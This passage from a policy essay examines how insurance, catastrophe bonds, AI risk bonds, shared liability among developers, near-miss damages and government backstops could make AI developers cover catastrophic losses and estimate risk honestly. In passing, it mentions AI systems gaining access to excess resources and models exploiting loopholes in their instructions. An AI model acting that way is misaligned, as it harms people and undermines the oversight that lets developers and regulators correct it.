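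Developers would have a strong incentive to use it. Outside insurance of $500 million would cost $30 million to $50 million a year, at 6% to 10% of the limit. Setting aside $500 million of the developer's own money would cost $25 million a year at the 5% rate used earlier, and a captive might be allowed to hold less than the full amount.

A complete ban may go further than necessary. If a captive buys reinsurance from an unrelated company, that company has money at stake and a reason to check the estimate. A rule could count only the reinsured part towards the requirement, as long as the reinsurer had no side agreement to recover its losses from the developer.

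### The warning from cyber insurance

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, legal scholars Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) use the history of cyber insurance to argue against relying on insurers. Cyber insurers usually assessed customers with long questionnaires, which often missed how a company had set up its safeguards. A company could truthfully say it used encryption even if the encryption was badly configured.

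Insurers couldn't measure security well, so they based most premiums on a customer's revenue or industry. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, companies that improved their security therefore often got no discount. Insurers also kept their assessments light because they feared losing customers to less demanding competitors. This is a serious problem for Weil's argument, because customers can shop for a lenient insurer much as they can for a lenient auditor.

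Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be even harder. Few insurers employ people who can examine an advanced model, and experts don't agree on which safeguards work best. An insurer might find it easier to hire lawyers who reduce what the developer owes than engineers who reduce the danger. A lower liability estimate could then be accurate even though the danger hasn't changed.

Trout replied on the Institute for Law & AI's blog, which had also published a version of their criticism. He says cyber insurers have started to scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on yearly questionnaires, and now agree on some basic security requirements, such as a second login step. He also argues that AI should be easier to test than nuclear power was, because people can cheaply attack a live model to see how it fails.

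He also argues that crude prices are useful. If the premium rises with a company's size and number of users, the company has a reason not to expand recklessly, even if the insurer can't judge its safeguards. A crude price would also remove the developer's gain from shading its estimate, because the estimate would no longer affect the premium. But it would give no discount to a developer that made the grid attack two-thirds less likely.

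Trout's reply is strongest for risks that insurers can test repeatedly. Scanning a developer's systems can reveal weak security, but it can't show how often serious groups will try to attack a power grid. For that part of the estimate, an insurer would have to rely on expert judgment, like everyone else.

Several advocates of AI insurance would profit from it. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which develops standards, audits and risk models for AI insurance. He says he finished the research before he joined and that AIUC didn't pay for it. Trout, Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist acknowledge in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that insurers still lack sophisticated risk models for the most advanced AI. Dattani co-founded AIUC and Kvist runs it, and the company hopes to supply those models. Dattani also sits on the board of METR, which has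 reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, and Kvist used to work at Anthropic.

### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already pass some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors through catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes the same for AI. Investors would put money into a separate company that did nothing except hold it in safe assets. The developer would pay them a yearly coupon, like an insurance premium. If a defined disaster occurred, the money would go towards compensation and the investors would lose some or all of it. Otherwise, they would get their money back when the bond ended.

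Because the money is set aside from the start, compensation for victims doesn't depend on whether an insurer can pay. The coupon the developer pays would also vary with a "Catastrophic Risk Index", an independent rating of its safety practices. Better practices would lower the coupon, but producing the rating would require much the same evidence as an audit.

The bond's contract has to define the disaster, and each way of doing so has a weakness. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, allows faster payment but may not match the harm, and might miss a grid attack that people directed. A trigger based on losses across the industry avoids arguments about whose model was responsible, but it makes each developer's own safety matter less. AI Frontiers suggests setting the money aside when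 a measurable event occurs and having a court later confirm who was liable.

The proposed price is

*coupon = expected loss × (1 + risk multiple)*

where the expected loss is a percentage of the investors' money and the risk multiple is their reward for taking the risk. Past catastrophe bonds had multiples of roughly 2 to 5. AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and a multiple of 4 to 6 for AI, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support bonds worth about $350 million to $500 million. AI Frontiers thinks the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, but even that is far below the $30 billion needed for the grid attack.

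A regulator couldn't work out the probability of disaster from the coupon alone. A 12% coupon could mean an expected loss of 2% and a multiple of 5, or an expected loss of 4% and a multiple of 2. Investors might also want extra because an AI disaster would probably hurt technology shares at the same time, though AI Frontiers suggests that they could offset this by betting against those shares. It also argues that if the bonds didn't sell at plausible prices, this would be a sign that the risk was higher than expected, but investors might also stay away because they didn't understand the product.

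Comparing bond prices between developers would be more useful. If two developers sold bonds with the same trigger at the same time and one had to pay investors twice as much, the regulator would have a good reason to examine that developer's estimate.

The bond's usefulness as a check would also depend on which losses it covered. A $500 million bond that paid out in any of the three scenarios would have a 2.21% chance of paying out each year. Understating the probability of the grid attack by two-thirds would lower the calculated chance only to 2.08%, so investors would barely notice. If the bond paid only for losses above $2 billion, the same understatement would cut the calculated chance from 0.21% to about 0.077%, so the coupon would depend mostly on the figure that the regulator wanted to check.

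Even then, a high risk multiple could make investors less careful. If they believed the expected loss was 0.077% and used a multiple of 4, they would receive about 0.38% a year, which is still more than their true expected loss of 0.21%. The margin protects them from the developer's error, so they have less reason to spend money finding it.

### Letting the developer choose the trigger

AI risk bonds are a similar proposal, but each developer would choose which bad outcome its bond covered. The developer would have to define that outcome before selling the bond, and investors would judge whether the terms were credible. Supporters of this design argue that nobody can list all the ways AI might misbehave, and that a fixed list would soon be out of date. They are concerned with harm from today's systems, such as models that exploit loopholes in their instructions, rather than the largest catastrophes.

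The mathematical model behind the idea describes the AI's effect on the world as a single number, with harm below zero. Let *μ* be the average effect investors expect, *s* the spread of possible effects and *τ* the level of harm that triggers the bond. Investors then think the chance of losing their money is

*q = 1 / (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s))*

They choose between the bond and a safe investment that returns *r* for each dollar. If *a* measures how much they dislike risk, they will buy the bond when its return in a year without a disaster is at least

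*R = r + (1/a) × ln[(1 − q) / (1 − q·e^(ar))]*

For example, suppose the safe investment pays 4%, so *r* is 1.04, and *a* is 1. Investors who think the chance of disaster is 2% will want a return of about 7.8% from the bond. If they think it is 1%, they will accept 5.9%. If *q·e^(ar)* is 1 or more, no return is high enough to sell the bond.

The developer can therefore pay less if investors expect better results on average, or if it convinces them that its system is predictable. If the average is 0 and the trigger is −10, reducing the spread from 2 to 1.5 cuts the perceived chance of a payout from 0.67% to 0.13%. The proposal treats this as a reward for disclosure, but disclosure lowers the payment only if it reassures investors. A developer that found an alarming flaw might have to pay more after revealing it, so it would still have a reason to hide it.

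The choice of trigger is a bigger problem. A bond that pays victims only after an extremely unlikely event is safer for investors, so they accept a lower return. Supporters say that investors would demand a higher return if the trigger were too narrow, but in their own model the return falls. Investors might charge more for vague wording, but they have no financial reason to care that a clear, narrow trigger leaves most victims without compensation. If these bonds counted towards required security, the regulator would need to choose the trigger or at least set a minimum standard for it.

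Investors also wouldn't need to understand AI, because they would compare bond returns and rely on auditors' ratings of the average effect and the spread. Yet the proposal accepts that auditors can't predict unpredictable behaviour and says they would certify only how well the developer manages risk. That certificate wouldn't tell investors the average effect or the spread. If investors all rely on the same rating, the market price may repeat the auditor's mistake. The proposal's safeguards against lenient auditors, such as rotation and random reviews, wouldn't make the behaviour easier to predict.

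### Making developers pay for one another

No policy or bond of a realistic size could cover all the losses from the epidemic. Friedman would make the other leading AI developers pay what the responsible one couldn't. When an insurer fails, American states similarly make the remaining insurers cover its customers' claims.

Suppose five developers each have $20 billion and a 0.2% yearly chance of causing a $30 billion grid attack. After an attack, the responsible developer would pay $20 billion and the other four would pay $2.5 billion each. On average, each developer would pay $40 million a year for its own attacks and $20 million for the others'. The $60 million total equals the yearly harm expected from each developer. The epidemic would still cost far more than the $100 billion the five have together.

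The developer's reason to be careful wouldn't change directly. If it cut its chance of causing an attack by two-thirds, it would save $26.7 million a year while reducing expected harm by $40 million. Its rivals would gain the other $13.3 million. Friedman expects them to respond by monitoring one another, sharing safety tools and agreeing on common practices. In this example, though, each rival would gain only $3.3 million a year, which may not pay for a serious investigation.

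Friedman would base each developer's share on a formula that could include computing power, model size and revenue. A developer couldn't easily understate those figures, but better safeguards wouldn't reduce its share. If the shares depended on the developers' own estimates instead, each developer would want to report a low one. Its rivals would have a reason to dispute that estimate, but they might also exaggerate the risk to hurt a competitor.

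A developer might take less care if others would pay for its accidents. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the developer spend everything it has first, but he worries that this could destroy a company whose safety research is valuable or let a less careful company buy its technology. The law could instead make the others pay earlier and treat their money as a loan that the developer must repay.

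### Damages for near misses

Courts could also make developers pay before a catastrophe happens. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when an AI causes a smaller harm that could easily have become a catastrophe. The Institute for Law & AI describes these as cases in which the developer can still afford to pay.

Let *U* be the part of a catastrophic loss that the developer couldn't pay, *p* the yearly chance of the catastrophe and *m* the yearly chance of a near miss. To make the developer bear the missing cost, the damages for each near miss should be

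*U × p / m*

A developer with $20 billion would leave $10 billion of the damage from the grid attack unpaid. If a near miss had a 2% chance of happening each year and the attack had a 0.2% chance, the damages for a near miss would be $1 billion. The developer could pay that, and it would add $20 million a year to its expected costs.

The epidemic would leave $980 billion unpaid. If near misses were ten times as likely as the epidemic, the damages would be $98 billion, which the developer couldn't pay either. For the method to work fully, near misses would have to be at least 49 times as likely, which would reduce the damages to $20 billion or less. Some catastrophes might come without warning, a limit the Institute for Law & AI also recognises.

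The law would have to change too. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* explains that courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness and have no precedent for basing them on harm that didn't happen.

Near-miss damages could make honest estimates more likely, because a series of near misses would show that an estimate was too low while the developer still had money. But the damages rise with the probability of catastrophe, *p*, so the developer would have a new reason to underreport it. The court should therefore use an independent estimate of *p*.

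The developer would also want to hide near misses, or to prevent small accidents without making large ones less likely. A discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledges this danger and proposes that courts charge the most for the kinds of small harm whose prevention would also do the most to prevent a catastrophe.

### A government layer

A government can cover losses that would bankrupt the whole insurance industry. After the September 11 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, many of them limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Major construction projects stalled because lenders often required that cover. The American government responded with a law under which it shares the cost of extreme terrorist attacks, with total payments capped at $100 billion a year. Weil suggests a similar scheme for AI, with a cap that Congress could set to match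 the danger.

A free government guarantee would help victims, but it would give nobody in the industry a reason to estimate the largest losses honestly. It could also make deliberately low estimates more harmful. If the government covers everything above the developer's required security, and a low estimate cuts that security from $30 billion to $2 billion, taxpayers take on $28 billion of the losses from the grid attack. The law should therefore set the point at which public money starts without using the developer's estimate.

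The government could charge for the cover. If the fee depended on the developer's own estimate, the developer would again save money by lowering the estimate, and no investor would lose money by accepting it. A flat fee would remove that incentive. American oil companies pay a flat fee per barrel into an oil spill fund, but careless companies pay the same rate as careful ones. Trout thinks such funds create the worst moral hazard of any form of insurance and make sense only alongside strict regulation.

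A fee based on independent estimates would be better, if the government could get good ones. Private insurers could help by covering the first layer of losses and sharing what their inspections found. Trout also proposes that they regularly work through possible disasters, as American terrorism insurers must. This would at least add scenarios that developers had left out, though the insurers would have little money at stake in the largest disasters.
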